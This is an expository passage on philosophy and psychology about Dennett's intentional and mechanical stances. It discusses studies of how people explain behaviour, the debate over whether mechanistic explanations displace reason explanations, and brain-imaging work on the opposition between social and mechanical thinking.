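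Observers who knew the person well gave no greater share of reasons than strangers did, and neither did observers who had been there when the behaviour happened. This is evidence against the idea that people give reasons more often for their own behaviour because they know their own reasons and have to guess at everyone else's. A friend learns more about someone's reasons, but also more about causes such as her childhood and her temper, so the share of reasons may stay the same.

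Changing the observers' motives had more effect. In the sixth study, students told a story from their lives and then explained some of their actions in it. Other students, who didn't know them, listened to the recordings and answered the same questions. The strangers gave an average of 1.04 reasons per act, while the storytellers gave 1.79. When the researchers asked strangers to make the storyteller look as good as possible, their average rose to 1.81.

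The experiment was small, with 29 pairs of students divided between the two conditions, and the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The result still suggests that observers can often think of reasons that they don't bother to mention. The extra reasons may not have been true. The strangers who wanted to flatter used words like "maybe" and "I guess" in 18 of their explanations of intentional acts, and 13 of those 18 gave reasons, so some of these strangers were clearly guessing.

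People may explain someone's behaviour by causes without first trying to make sense of it. A student who says that a stranger did something because the stranger is lazy may not have tried to work out how things looked to her, since a remark about her character is quicker. Dennett's order of retreat doesn't allow for this, because on his account people turn to causes only after they have tried to make sense of someone and failed.

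### When someone does something strange

The order of retreat is meant for behaviour that surprises people, so the best test of it is to ask them to explain such behaviour. In *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, Joanna Korman and Malle asked participants in four studies to explain puzzling actions in their own words, then counted how often they mentioned mental states, traits and other background factors.

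Participants overwhelmingly explained puzzling actions by mental states, more so than ordinary actions, and struggled to come up with traits or other background factors. This suggests that people don't respond to odd behaviour by deciding that the person is odd, since they would then have talked more about personality. Korman's (2017) dissertation, *Puzzles of Human Behavior*, presents the work as a study of how people repair a breakdown in their understanding of an action. For example, when a man waters his garden in the rain, his neighbours can make sense of this by supposing that he is testing a new hose, but calling him eccentric would leave them as puzzled as before.

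This strongly supports Dennett's claim that people are slow to question someone's rationality. They first revise their view of what the man wants or believes, which makes the watering sensible again.

The pattern was less clear in the fourth study by Malle and colleagues, in which participants recalled a puzzling action by a stranger or by someone they knew. For strangers, they gave reasons and causal histories about equally often, with averages of 0.46 and 0.49. Some of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers counted, because a causal history can also mention a mental state. "She doesn't realise that every vote counts" is about Kim's mind, but it isn't her reason for staying at home. People still seem to explain puzzling actions by what is in someone's mind, but they don't always give a reason.

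### Are two stances enough?

Malle's participants explained things that had already happened. Dennett is also concerned with prediction, and some philosophers think that people predict one another mostly without considering reasons. Kristin Andrews, the best known of these pluralists, thinks that beliefs and desires are only one of many things people use to predict each other, along with traits, habits, social roles and the situation.

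People can predict what someone will do without considering that person's reasons. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu because that is what waiters do. A woman expects her neighbour to leave the house at eight because he did so the last two days. Someone getting into a lift expects the other passengers to face the door, and has probably never wondered what they want to achieve by doing so.

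Philosophers have tended to leave such predictions out when they define folk psychology, the everyday practice of understanding people. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014) collects about a dozen definitions of it as a theory, a body of lore, a set of concepts or a skill. Many mention beliefs and desires, but hardly any mention character. Gall asks, as the pluralists do, how emotions and character traits fit in.

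Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people think about character. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) reviews the tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation fully explains, as when a customer decides that a shop assistant is a cheerful person because she smiles at everyone, although her employer requires it. This is compatible with Malle's finding that only 5 per cent of explanations mention traits, because people can judge what someone is like without using that judgement to explain what she did. The customer may rely on his belief that the assistant is cheerful when he decides which till to queue at, and never use it to explain anything.

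A defender of the two stances can reply that all these predictions are shortcuts within one stance or the other. Suppose the kitchen catches fire just after the diner sits down. If she now expects the waiter to run for the door, she can see him as a sensible man with a job to do, and knowing his role merely saved her from working out what he would do. If she still expects a menu, she is treating him like a vending machine. We can sort the neighbour's habit in a similar way. If he leaves at eight because his work starts at nine, he will stay in bed on a public holiday. If he leaves at eight whatever the day, the prediction belongs to the design stance, as the attendant's does.

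Traits also divide between the two stances. Greed belongs to the intentional stance because it concerns what a man wants, so knowing he is greedy helps others predict what he will do next. Clumsiness is a mechanical trait, since it describes how his movements tend to go wrong and doesn't help predict what he will decide.

The reply preserves the classification, partly because the mechanical stance includes every prediction that someone makes without asking what it would be rational to do. Anything the pluralists propose will therefore fall under one stance or the other. The drawback is that "mechanical" becomes a very broad term. It covers a woman who sets her watch by her neighbour, even though she has only noticed a regularity and knows nothing about how he is built.

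The reply gives less support to Dennett's claim that people start by assuming rationality. The fire example shows that the diner can think about the waiter's interests, but not that she was doing so when she sat down. She seems to have relied on his role first and considered his reasons only when the role was no longer a good guide, which is nearly the reverse of Dennett's order. The results on puzzling actions fit this role-first order well, because participants appealed to mental states more when an action was unexpected than when it was ordinary. Dennett may be right about how people respond to surprising behaviour, and the pluralists may be right about the rest.

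### How people describe their own switching

Some people notice themselves changing stance. *To what degree do you model people as agents?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, grew out of a conversation at a meetup in Ottawa. Almost everyone at the table recognised the habit of thinking of some people as agents and others as complex systems, though some did it much more than others. They compared it to the difference between game characters controlled by players and those controlled by the computer. The group was small and unusually interested in its own thinking, so we can't infer from it how common the habit is, but its members describe the habit in useful detail.

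The writer predicts what a brother will do by imagining having the brother's aims, intelligence and expertise, and finds that this works better than going by his past behaviour. For certain other people, past behaviour works better, and the writer barely considers what they say they want. The two methods roughly correspond to the intentional stance and the design stance, and the writer chooses between them as Dennett would, by seeing which predicts better.

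But "agent" has other meanings in the discussion. The writer also uses it for people who can solve a problem when someone comes to them in tears, and for people with surprising ideas. One commenter defines an agent as someone with planning ability, willpower and energy to spare. These meanings have little to do with how one explains a person. A friend who can't help with a broken bicycle still has reasons for what he does, and calling him a complex system may only be a complaint about him.

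Whether the writer counts someone as an agent affects how the writer talks to them. If an agent breaks a promise, the writer asks, "You said you would do Y, why didn't you?" If anyone else does, the writer skips the blame and asks what made it hard for them and whether the two of them can fix it together. In Malle's terms, the writer asks agents for a reason and looks for causes with everyone else.

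The writer doesn't always switch to explaining by causes when the evidence calls for it. The writer's roommate keeps saying she will do the dishes and then doesn't. Going by her record, the writer ranks her among the least agent-like people around and could confidently predict the dirty dishes. But she is also the writer's best friend, so the writer still expects her to keep her word and gets angry every time she doesn't. On Dennett's account, people adjust to one another's failings as they learn about them. The writer knows about this failing but hasn't adjusted, apparently because it would feel like demoting the friend.

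Another commenter follows Dennett's order more closely. When a nearby driver does something unexpected, this commenter's first thought is usually "what does he know that I don't?" There might be a child in the road or a lane closed ahead. From talking to other motorists, the commenter gathers that most of them start by wondering what that idiot is doing.

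## Does finding the mechanism show that there was no reason?

People sometimes drop an explanation that cites reasons because they have learned what physically produced the behaviour. Dennett gives two cases early in *Mechanism and Responsibility*. In one, a man's foot flies out and hits somebody in the seat of the trousers. It looks like a well-aimed kick, and anyone watching would wonder what the victim had done to deserve it. Then a doctor shows that a freak epileptic discharge in the man's brain sent the nerve impulses that contracted his leg muscles. After that, nobody looks for a motive or blames him.

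The other case is a man who cannot, or will not, say the word "father". He seems otherwise normal and is surprised at his inability. A psychoanalyst attributes it to unconscious hatred of his father. A layman thinks the man is playing a joke, and has probably bet someone that he can go a year without saying the word. Then a neurosurgeon finds that an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, has left a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and that the lesion causes the gap in his vocabulary. The psychoanalyst and the layman both seem to have been wrong.

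Some philosophers have drawn a general principle from cases like these, namely that a true mechanistic explanation of a piece of behaviour makes any reason explanation of it false. This is displacement. Together with mechanism, the thesis that all human movement has a complete physical explanation, it gives a short argument:

1. Every movement of a human body has a complete mechanistic explanation.
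2. If a movement has a complete mechanistic explanation, any reason explanation of it is false.
3. Therefore, every reason explanation of a human movement is false.

If the argument is sound, nobody has ever done anything for a reason, such as climbing a ladder to fetch a hat. In *Tropism and Equivocation*, a critical study of Dennett's paper, Strander extends the argument to responsibility. We can hold people responsible only for what we can explain by their reasons, so nobody would be responsible for anything. Dennett expects the first premise to turn out true, apart perhaps from some randomness in the brain. Randomness wouldn't show that people act for reasons, because a random discharge is no more a motive for kicking someone than any other discharge. He therefore attacks the second premise.

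The two cases support that premise less than they seem to. Suppose the layman was right, and the man made his bet on Monday and suffered the lesion on Tuesday. The bet still stands after the neurosurgeon finds the lesion, so the man has a reason for not saying "father" and is also unable to say it. His friends would probably stop believing in the bet, because their only evidence for it was that he didn't say the word, and the lesion explains that. But they would be mistaken. Finding a mechanism can take away the grounds for believing in a reason without showing that there was no reason.

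### Malcolm's man on the ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Norman Malcolm (1968) defends displacement without relying on cases of illness or injury. He imagines a theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every bodily movement except those produced by outside forces. Under each of its laws, an organism with a certain structure makes a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state, and no law mentions a desire or an intention.

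A man climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof and he wants it back. Malcolm also sets out this everyday explanation as an argument. If a man wants to retrieve his hat and believes that he must climb a ladder to do so, he will climb it unless something interferes. This man had the desire and the belief, and nothing interfered, so he climbed. A fear of heights would count as interference, as would a suspicion that someone was going to take the ladder away while he was on the roof.

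The two explanations look alike, but their general premises are of different kinds. The neural law could have been false, and scientists need evidence for it. Malcolm thinks the principle about the hat is true because of what the words mean. If a man knows there is a ladder, isn't afraid of it and has nothing to stop him, yet stays on the ground, we would say he didn't really want his hat. A discovery about the brain couldn't prove this principle false, but could only show that it never applies to anyone, much as finding that there are no unicorns wouldn't refute the definition of a unicorn.

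Malcolm thinks that a complete neural theory would show that the man did not climb the ladder for a reason. According to the theory, the man's neural state is sufficient for his movements, so Malcolm argues that he would have moved in the same way even if he had not wanted his hat. But if he climbed *because* he wanted his hat, he wouldn't have climbed without that desire. Malcolm concludes that the reason explanation is false, and that every other reason explanation is false too, since the theory covers every movement.

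Malcolm also makes the point with the example of a man who turns a doorknob. The door opens, but we then learn that a hidden electric mechanism opened it at that moment and that turning the knob had no effect. We can no longer say that the man opened the door. He might reply that he at least turned the knob, until somebody finds a second mechanism that turned it independently of his hand. He can still say that he moved his hand, but the neural theory explains that motion without regard to his intention. Malcolm concludes that a believer in the theory could say "he moved his hand" only in the way we say it of a sleeper, meaning that his hand moved.

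The weak step is the claim that the man would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat. If his neural state is sufficient for climbing, he climbs whenever he is in it, but it doesn't follow that he would have been in it without the desire. If his brain gets into that state only when he wants something from the roof, then he wouldn't have climbed without the desire. Similarly, the state of a calculator's circuits is sufficient for it to show 108, but it wouldn't have shown 108 if the user had pressed different keys. Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm almost at once with a case of this sort, in which the laws of nature ensure that the desire and the neural state never occur apart. Jaegwon Kim (1989) describes Goldman's reply in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*.

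The door example has the same weakness. The man doesn't count as opening the door, because the hidden mechanism would have opened it whether or not he turned the knob. If turning the knob had started the mechanism, he would have opened the door *by means of* it, as people do with automatic garage doors. Similarly, the nerves and muscles that move his hand give us reason to doubt that he moved it only if they would have moved it regardless of what he intended.

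Malcolm argues against three ways a mechanist might tie intentions to neural states. On the first view, the man's intention is a neural state. Malcolm answers that nobody could discover an intention's location in the brain, and that stipulating a location would not be a discovery. On the second view, epiphenomenalism, the neural state causes both the climb and the intention, but the intention has no effects. Malcolm objects that the link between intending and doing would then be an accident, and that we could imagine a world in which people always did what they intended not to do. The third view, logical behaviourism, defines an intention by the behaviour that expresses it. Malcolm objects that the definition would need to list everything that might interfere, and that the list would mention further beliefs and desires. For example, a man may stop at the foot of the ladder because he thinks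 he will look ridiculous.

Malcolm's objections to epiphenomenalism and behaviourism are good, but his case against identifying intentions with neural states is much less convincing. The oddness of asking where in the brain an intention is doesn't show that it is nowhere. People discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, although the two terms differ in meaning. Malcolm also asks how having an intention could be the same property as being in a neural state, when the two might merely always occur together. This is a fair question, but it leaves the matter open. His argument requires him to show that the man's desire and his neural state could be separated, as the knob and the hidden mechanism were.

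### MacIntyre on changing someone's mind

Alasdair MacIntyre argued for a similar conclusion in 1957, in a passage that Dennett quotes. MacIntyre calls behaviour rational if and only if a logically relevant consideration can influence or inhibit it. Suppose a woman is about to drive to the coast when a friend tells her that the road is flooded, and she stays at home. If this information was necessary and sufficient to change her mind, MacIntyre says, then on this occasion there can't have been any other sufficient condition, such as the state of her glands. Physiologists may explain more and more irrational behaviour, he argues, but they could never show that rational behaviour has causes of this kind.

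MacIntyre is right about some causes. If the information was necessary, nothing could have changed the woman's mind without it. This rules out a surge of hormones that would have kept her at home whatever her friend had said, but not the brain state produced by listening to her friend, because that state includes the effect of what she heard. A full account of her brain could therefore give a sufficient cause of her staying at home without contradicting anything MacIntyre says about the information.

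MacIntyre comes close to saying this himself. He concludes that rational behaviour is not the effect of sufficient conditions "operating independently of the agent's deliberation". Dennett complains that MacIntyre has no right to that phrase, but the conclusion is true only because of it. The phrase also makes the conclusion compatible with mechanism, since a mechanist can regard the woman's deliberation as one of the processes in her brain.

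Strander thinks that MacIntyre confuses two senses of "determine". Suppose that scoring more than seven determines whether a roll of two dice counts as good. Chance can still affect how the dice fall. Similarly, openness to argument may make behaviour count as rational even though events in the brain cause it. Strander credits M. C. Bradley with a related reply, that MacIntyre moves from a fact about people's reasons to a fact about the causes of their actions. The dice example makes the confusion clear, but Strander's reconstruction leaves out the step about necessary and sufficient conditions, on which MacIntyre's argument depends.

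### Reasons without breakdowns

Dennett has several replies to displacement. One is the point he made with the desk calculator, that not assuming that something is rational is different from assuming that it is irrational. The kick and the missing word are both breakdowns, so they make it easy to confuse the two.

This explains why the two cases are so persuasive, but it doesn't answer Malcolm's objection that, if the neural theory is true, the man's wanting his hat played no part in his climbing the ladder. Malcolm never suggests that the man is irrational, and he could agree that climbing was what a sensible man who wanted his hat would do, as 108 is what a mathematician would write down. To answer the objection, Dennett has to explain how reasons can affect what a mechanism does.

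Dennett allows mechanistic explanations one kind of priority, since only the mechanical stance can predict a lapse. The man's wife expects him to climb the ladder because he wants his hat and is not afraid of heights. If a neurologist can see that he is about to have a seizure, she should believe the neurologist. But in that case the man doesn't climb, so her prediction is false. When he does climb, the neurologist and the wife make the same prediction, and the neurologist's success doesn't show that the wife was wrong about why he climbed.

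### The wasp and the twenty volumes

Dennett also suspects that MacIntyre thinks a mechanism must be too rigid to be rational. He illustrates what is right in this thought with a story about a digger wasp, *Sphex*, from Dean Wooldridge's *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This looks thoughtful, but if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to look around again. According to the story, one experimenter made her do this forty times.

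Suppose engineers try to improve the wasp. They think of a situation she can't handle, add a routine for it, and move on to the next. However long they continue, there will always be another situation they haven't provided for. Dennett says every finite mechanism is like the wasp in this sense, and so are people if they are mechanisms. But this shows only that people can't be perfectly rational, and there was already plenty of evidence of that.

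The story is unreliable. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. One of Fabre's wasps did repeat the routine forty times. But in another colony of the same species, after two or three rounds, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, in a third place, the wasps repeated the routine every time. The popular science book that was probably Wooldridge's source also mentions an American wasp that stopped repeating herself. Wooldridge left this out, and Dennett went on using the story for thirty years.

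Dennett's argument still holds after the correction, which may even strengthen it. A wasp that changes her routine after three rounds is presumably as much a mechanism as one that never does, so a mechanism need not be as rigid as the story suggests. But the wasp seems irrelevant to MacIntyre's position. Strander notes that MacIntyre requires only that *some* relevant consideration be able to influence the behaviour, while Dennett answers him as though he had required that *any* relevant consideration be able to do so.

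Dennett makes better use of the wasp when he discusses the length of an explanation. When the explanation is short, as with a knee jerk or the lesion, we conclude that the behaviour merely happened to the person. But suppose a physiologist gives us twenty volumes describing how a man's brain controls his behaviour. Dennett denies that we can draw the same conclusion about this man, since we drew it in the other cases only because they were simple.

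In *Mechanism and Rationality*, which defends the view that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible, Williamson (1988) finds it "difficult to see what difference this would make". Twenty volumes on nerve pathways would still describe a series of physical causes, and the man's reasons would be missing from them, as they were from the report on the lesion. Williamson is right that length makes no difference in itself, since a full account of a hurricane would also fill twenty volumes without showing that the hurricane had reasons.

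But the volumes on the man, unlike those on the hurricane, would have to describe what he does when someone shouts that the ladder is rotten, that the hat has blown down again, or that it was never his hat. The neurosurgeon's report on the lesion can be short because there are no such responses to describe. The man with the lesion won't say "father" even if his friends offer him money, explain that the joke is over, or beg him. So the important difference between the long mechanism and the short one is how much the behaviour depends on what the person learns, and length is at most a sign of this.

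### Arguments are causes too

Dennett's most important reply develops this point. He cites Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that one roughly shows something to be a reason by arguing against it. Nobody can argue with a cannon-ball in flight, but Dennett points out that presenting an argument to a person has physical effects. It sets the air moving and the listener's eardrums vibrating, and it changes the listener's brain in ways that are hard to trace. So the fact that something caused a man's action doesn't show that nobody could have talked him out of it. If somebody had tried, the causes would have been different, and perhaps the action would have been too.

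Speech can affect a listener without the listener responding to what was said. If someone creeps up behind a man and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear, the man flinches. He does what he was asked to do, but he isn't complying with the request, because any other loud noise would have made him flinch too. In Dennett's terms, the shout worked by short-circuit. By contrast, a man who stops climbing because his wife calls out that his hat is on the lawn is responding to the information she gave him.

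This answers Malcolm's argument. If the wife had told her husband before he set out that the hat was on the lawn, the news would have changed the neural states that led to the climb, and he would have stayed on the ground. So he would not have climbed regardless of what he believed. But the leg of the man with the epileptic discharge would have swung out even if he had just learned that his victim was an old friend.

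False information can also work in this way. A man who gives up his house because of a forged deed has reasons, though they are bad ones. Dennett says that the forger has exploited the man's ability to respond to evidence but has not tampered with it. Implanting a belief by surgery would tamper with that ability.

The distinction is harder to draw when the short-circuit comes later. Suppose a man dreads giving a speech and realises that fainting would get him out of it. The thought excites him so much that he faints. He took in his situation in the normal way, his belief and desire would make fainting sensible, and together they caused it. Even so, he didn't faint in order to avoid the speech. If somebody had told him that the speech was cancelled, he would have stayed calm and wouldn't have fainted, so his fainting also depended on what he believed.

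Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it shows that dependence on information is not enough to make something a reason. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have found it very hard to say what that way is. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a complete answer is impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, such an answer would provide strict laws connecting mental states with physical ones, and Davidson holds that there are none. Dennett's contrast between information and short-circuit therefore separates the clear cases, but it doesn't define acting for a reason.

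### Do the reasons do anything?

Williamson objects more generally that Dennett's way of reconciling the two kinds of explanation leads to epiphenomenalism. If someone takes the intentional stance merely because it predicts well, then "he wanted his hat" may be useful to say about the man on the ladder even if no desire helped to move him.

Puttergill makes a similar argument in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* (1997). In his example, Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. We don't blame her if she did it during an epileptic seizure, but we do if she did it because she couldn't own the vase and didn't want anyone else to have it. When we blame her, we mean that her spite made her break it. Puttergill calls this way of explaining people the "folk stance". He accepts that Dennett has reconciled mechanism with the thinner intentional stance, but denies that this helps reconcile mechanism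 with the folk stance, which people actually use to judge one another.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats beliefs and desires *only* as aids to prediction, as Dennett often seems to. His definition of an intentional system, for instance, doesn't require the thing to have real beliefs. But the argument about information doesn't depend on that definition. It concerns what happens in a man's brain when his wife calls out to him, and according to it, her words really affect where he goes. If Dennett relies on this argument, he can say that the man's belief about his hat made a difference to what he did. He must then explain how that belief is related to the neural states that also produced the movement.

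### Kim and the trouble with two explanations

Kim reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman to press that question, using Malcolm's example of a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat. His principle of explanatory exclusion is that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. He grants Goldman a case in which the man's desire for his hat and belief about the ladder never occur together without a certain neural state. In this case, the desire and belief are sufficient for the climb, and so is the neural state. Kim then asks how the desire and belief are related to the neural state.

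Kim thinks we can't just accept both explanations without saying how they are related. If the desire and the neural state are two separate sufficient causes, then the climb has more causes than it needs, like the death of a man whom two gunmen shoot at the same instant. This may happen now and then, but it would be very odd if it happened every time anyone acted. If the two always occur together, perhaps each is only part of a single cause, but then neither explanation is complete. A desire also has to work through the nerves, because it isn't plausible that it acts on the muscles directly, which would be a kind of telekinesis.

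Kim therefore concludes that the two causes must be the same, or one must depend on the other. Malcolm and Goldman disagreed about whether the same behaviour can have both kinds of explanation. Kim thinks it can, provided that at least one explanation is incomplete or depends on the other. This claim is much weaker than displacement. The man may well have climbed because he wanted his hat, but that explanation can't be both complete in itself and independent of the state of his brain.

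Kim's exclusion principle rests on the view that an explanation is correct only if the cause it gives really is a cause. Kim says the principle is plausible on any account of explanation except a wholly fictionalist or instrumentalist one, which treats explanations as useful fictions or tools. Dennett could therefore avoid the principle by treating reason explanations purely as tools for prediction. But he would then have no reply to Williamson and Puttergill, who complain that such tools give us no information about what moved the man. He does better to accept the principle and agree that reasons depend on the brain, as his own argument about information suggests.

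Several critics still think the principle is too strong. Lee McIntyre, in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* (2002), argues that people explain events under some description, and that one event can have many descriptions. "Why did his left foot rise to the third rung?" and "Why did he go up to the roof?" may be about the same movements, but an answer to one need not answer the other. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, objects that Kim relies on an implausible account of when two explanations count as different, and she would replace his principle with a far weaker one.

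An old suggestion is that reasons explain actions while neurophysiology explains movements. Malcolm replied that the two explanations still conflict when people offer both for a man's climbing a ladder on a particular occasion, since he can't climb without moving his arms and legs. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find that none of the standard versions of the suggestion entirely succeeds against Kim. The difference between describing an action and describing a movement does seem to show why people still want both explanations. But it doesn't show that the explanations are independent, and Kim's principle allows any number of explanations that aren't independent.

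Bennett asks the more practical question of why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations, since they rest on principles that are wider, deeper and potentially more precise. He prefers the answer he gives about the animal that seeks food in many different ways, which is that explanation by goals groups cases that physiology would treat separately. The man might have fetched his hat with a ladder, a long pole or the help of a neighbour's son. His muscles would have moved quite differently each time, but he would have had the same reason. Another possible answer is that chemistry can't explain some human movements, but Bennett says that nobody believes this today. A third, which Dennett sometimes uses, is that we often don't know the chemistry. This is a poor defence of reasons, because it would no longer hold once we had the twenty volumes.

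Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, instead makes the principle stricter. Kim had once thought that a mental event could count as a cause because it depends on a physical one, but by 2005 he was calling this "only a gimmick with no meaning". Moore argues that we should be equally strict about explanations. For example, people used to explain sleep by tiredness. If scientists can explain sleep completely by the repair and rebuilding of connections between nerve cells, the explanation no longer needs to include tiredness. On Moore's view, this stricter principle threatens reason explanations if mental states are nothing over and above physical ones, but not if they are distinct from the physical states on which they depend.

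Even if Moore is right, it doesn't follow that the explanation we leave out is false. Someone who fully describes the nerve cells need not mention tiredness, but the child may still have fallen asleep because she was tired. Displacement is the claim that the mechanistic explanation makes the reason explanation false, and we can't establish that by showing that the reason explanation is unnecessary.

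### The displacement that survives

A limited form of displacement remains. If the mechanism that produced a piece of behaviour bypassed the person's beliefs and desires, then any explanation that gives those beliefs and desires as the person's reasons is false. The doctor discovers that the kick was produced in this way. Even if the man had hated his victim for years and longed to kick him, that was not why he kicked him.

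The man with the bet shows why the word "actually" matters. After Tuesday, he couldn't say "father" even if he wanted to. But suppose he spends Wednesday avoiding the word to win his money, saying "my mother's husband" instead. The lesion prevents nothing that day, because he never tries to say "father". He avoids the word because of the bet, just as a man may stay in a room because he likes the company, without knowing that someone has locked the door. His friends would need to know not only that he has a lesion, but also whether he tried to say the word and failed.

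Malcolm ends with a case that seems to extend the limited form to everyone. A small boy playing catch misses the ball and runs after it. Malcolm supposes that a technician can predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the state of his nervous system, "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball". The technician can also take control of the boy's nervous system and make him run. It then turns out that in many cases when the boy seemed to be chasing the ball by himself, the processes inside him were exactly the same as when the technician was in control. If this happened often enough, Malcolm says, we would stop thinking that desires influence what other people do.

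But the two kinds of run can differ in what starts and sustains those processes. If somebody kicks the ball to the left while the technician is in control, the boy's legs carry him on to where the ball was. When the boy is chasing the ball himself, light from it reaches his eyes, his neural states change, and he turns left. The technician can predict the turn without mentioning the ball only because the ball has already affected the neural states the technician is reading.

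## Can someone hold both stances at once?

Even if displacement is false, and the boy runs both because he wants the ball and because of the state of his nervous system, someone watching him may be unable to think of him in both ways at the same moment. The psychological question of whether one person can keep two explanations in mind may have a different answer from the logical question of whether both can be true. The lines of a well-known drawing fit both a duck and a rabbit, but people generally see only one animal at a time. People also hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, so being able to combine two explanations easily doesn't show that they are compatible.

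"At once" is ambiguous too. Suppose a goalkeeper lets in a goal, and her coach thinks she expected a shot to the left and that her knee is too stiff for her to change direction. He can believe both things for weeks, thinking about one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The harder question is whether he can think about both in the same few seconds, or whether thinking about one interferes with thinking about the other.

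### Beliefs, feelings and mechanisms

Anthony Jack, a cognitive scientist, and Philip Robbins, a philosopher, argued in 2006 that people think about minds in two ways. One is Dennett's intentional stance. The other, which they called the phenomenal stance, is thinking of someone as a conscious being with feelings. Philosophers use "phenomenal" for what an experience is like for the person having it, such as the throb of a toothache. In *The genuine problem of consciousness*, Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff write that the intentional stance helps people compete and cooperate, while the phenomenal stance has a special role in social bonding and moral thinking.

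Dennett's hunter takes the intentional stance toward the tiger without considering what the bullet will feel like. A father who rocks a crying newborn cares how she feels, and may have no view about what she believes. The phenomenal stance differs in this way from Dennett's personal stance, which adds moral commitment to the intentional stance. Robbins and Jack think moral concern comes from attributing experience.

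On their view, people can easily take the intentional and mechanical stances toward the same object. Computer users say "it decided to erase my document" about something they know to be a machine. The greater tension is between thinking of something as a mechanism and thinking of it as a being that feels.

The computer is a weak example, because talking about it as if it had a mind may be only a manner of speaking, like cursing a stalled car. The programmer of a chess computer is a better example. She may say that the computer moved its queen back to protect a rook, and that it cares too much about rooks because she set a number in the program too high. She needs both parts of this explanation to correct the fault, and she doesn't seem to find them hard to combine.

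Jack and colleagues explain the tension over feelings with an imaginary robot called René, after Descartes. René's makers gave him one system for understanding physical objects and another for understanding other robots and his own inner states. The systems developed independently, so René can recognise his inner states but can't describe them in mechanical terms. He is therefore inclined to believe that minds and physical things are fundamentally different. The researchers think that people are built in much the same way, and that the mind–body problem comes from our having two ways of thinking rather than from a real division between minds and physical things.

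René's systems are separate, but that alone wouldn't stop him from using both at once, just as a person can hum while walking. The stances compete only if using one system also suppresses the other. Jack and his co-authors suggested that this suppression happens in the human brain, and Jack later called the idea the opposing domains hypothesis.

### Is it consciousness that people care about?

In *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, Wyrwa (2025) rejects the idea that moral concern depends on attributing conscious experience. One of his objections is that ordinary people don't seem to have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery had already questioned the assumption that philosophers took this concept from common sense. If people have never thought of the taste of coffee, the look of a red wall and the pain of a burn as the same kind of thing, they can hardly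 base their moral concern on attributing that kind of thing to others.

Wyrwa also complains that supporters of the phenomenal stance often treat conscious states and emotions as the same. Seeing a red wall is a conscious state but not an emotion, and there may be emotions that nobody is conscious of. He adds that attributing conscious states to someone also affects how much people regard that person as a moral *agent*, someone who can do right or wrong. He reports experiments in which some of these attributions lowered moral concern for the person. This might happen, for example, with a man who enjoys other people's pain.

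Wyrwa instead proposes an "affective stance", in which people care about those they see as having emotions and moods. Theriault and Young (2014) review a different challenge, in which Sytsma and Machery argue that moral standing depends on agency as well as experience.

Of Wyrwa's two main objections, the one about concepts is weaker. People can respond to something without having a general concept of it, as children correct each other's grammar before anyone has taught them what a verb is. But the objection about emotions seems right. The newborn's father responds to her distress, and it would be odd to say he responds equally to her seeing the wallpaper. Still, Wyrwa's argument only changes the account of *which* mental states attract concern. It doesn't settle whether thinking about those states interferes with thinking about mechanisms.

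### The girl and the snowmobile

Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, looked for this interference with a brain scanner. Researchers already knew that many demanding tasks raise activity in one set of brain regions, the task-positive network, and lower it in another, the default mode network. The default network got its name because it is more active when people lie in the scanner with nothing to do, so many researchers linked it with daydreaming or attention to oneself. Jack and colleagues suspected that people use both networks to understand the outside world, the default network for thinking about minds and the task-positive network for thinking about physical objects.

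The researchers scanned 45 students as they solved social and mechanical problems, each presented as text or video. In one social text, a girl called Sue climbs on a chair and takes a handful of sweets that her mother has forbidden, then feels guilty and puts them back. In one mechanical text, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and immediately brakes. The flare keeps its forward speed, so it lands ahead of him.

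| Problem | Example of a question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social text | Does Sue's mother know what Sue tried to do? | 80.4% |
| Social video | Does the man think the woman is angry? | 85.3% |
| Mechanical text | Will the flare land in front of the snowmobile? | 65.7% |
| Mechanical video | Would water flow if the tube had a large hole in it? | 71.7% |

Students had 20 seconds to read the text or watch the video and 7 seconds to answer yes or no. Between problems they rested while looking at a red cross. Without these rest periods, the researchers could only have compared the two kinds of problem with each other, and couldn't have told whether mechanical problems suppressed the social regions or merely left them idle.

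Both kinds of social problem raised activity above its resting level in parts of the default network and lowered it below that level in parts of the task-positive network. Both kinds of mechanical problem did the reverse. In these students, 54 per cent of the surface of the cortex responded differently to social and mechanical problems, though the figure fell to 21 per cent in a stricter analysis that allows conclusions about people in general.

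Jack and colleagues then examined scans of 396 other people who were resting and had never seen the problems. In these scans, activity in some regions tended to fall when activity in the mechanical network rose. These regions matched those that had become more active during the social problems and less active during the mechanical ones, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the reverse pattern was 0.91. The opposition between the networks therefore doesn't seem to come from something peculiar to the problems.

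It doesn't seem to come from difficulty or attention either. The social problems were easier on average, but the difference in brain activity remained when the researchers compared the harder half of the social problems with the easier half of the mechanical ones. The social texts were also about 11 words longer, so they required more reading, yet they lowered activity in regions that people use for visual attention. All four kinds of problem directed attention outward, to unfamiliar people or objects.

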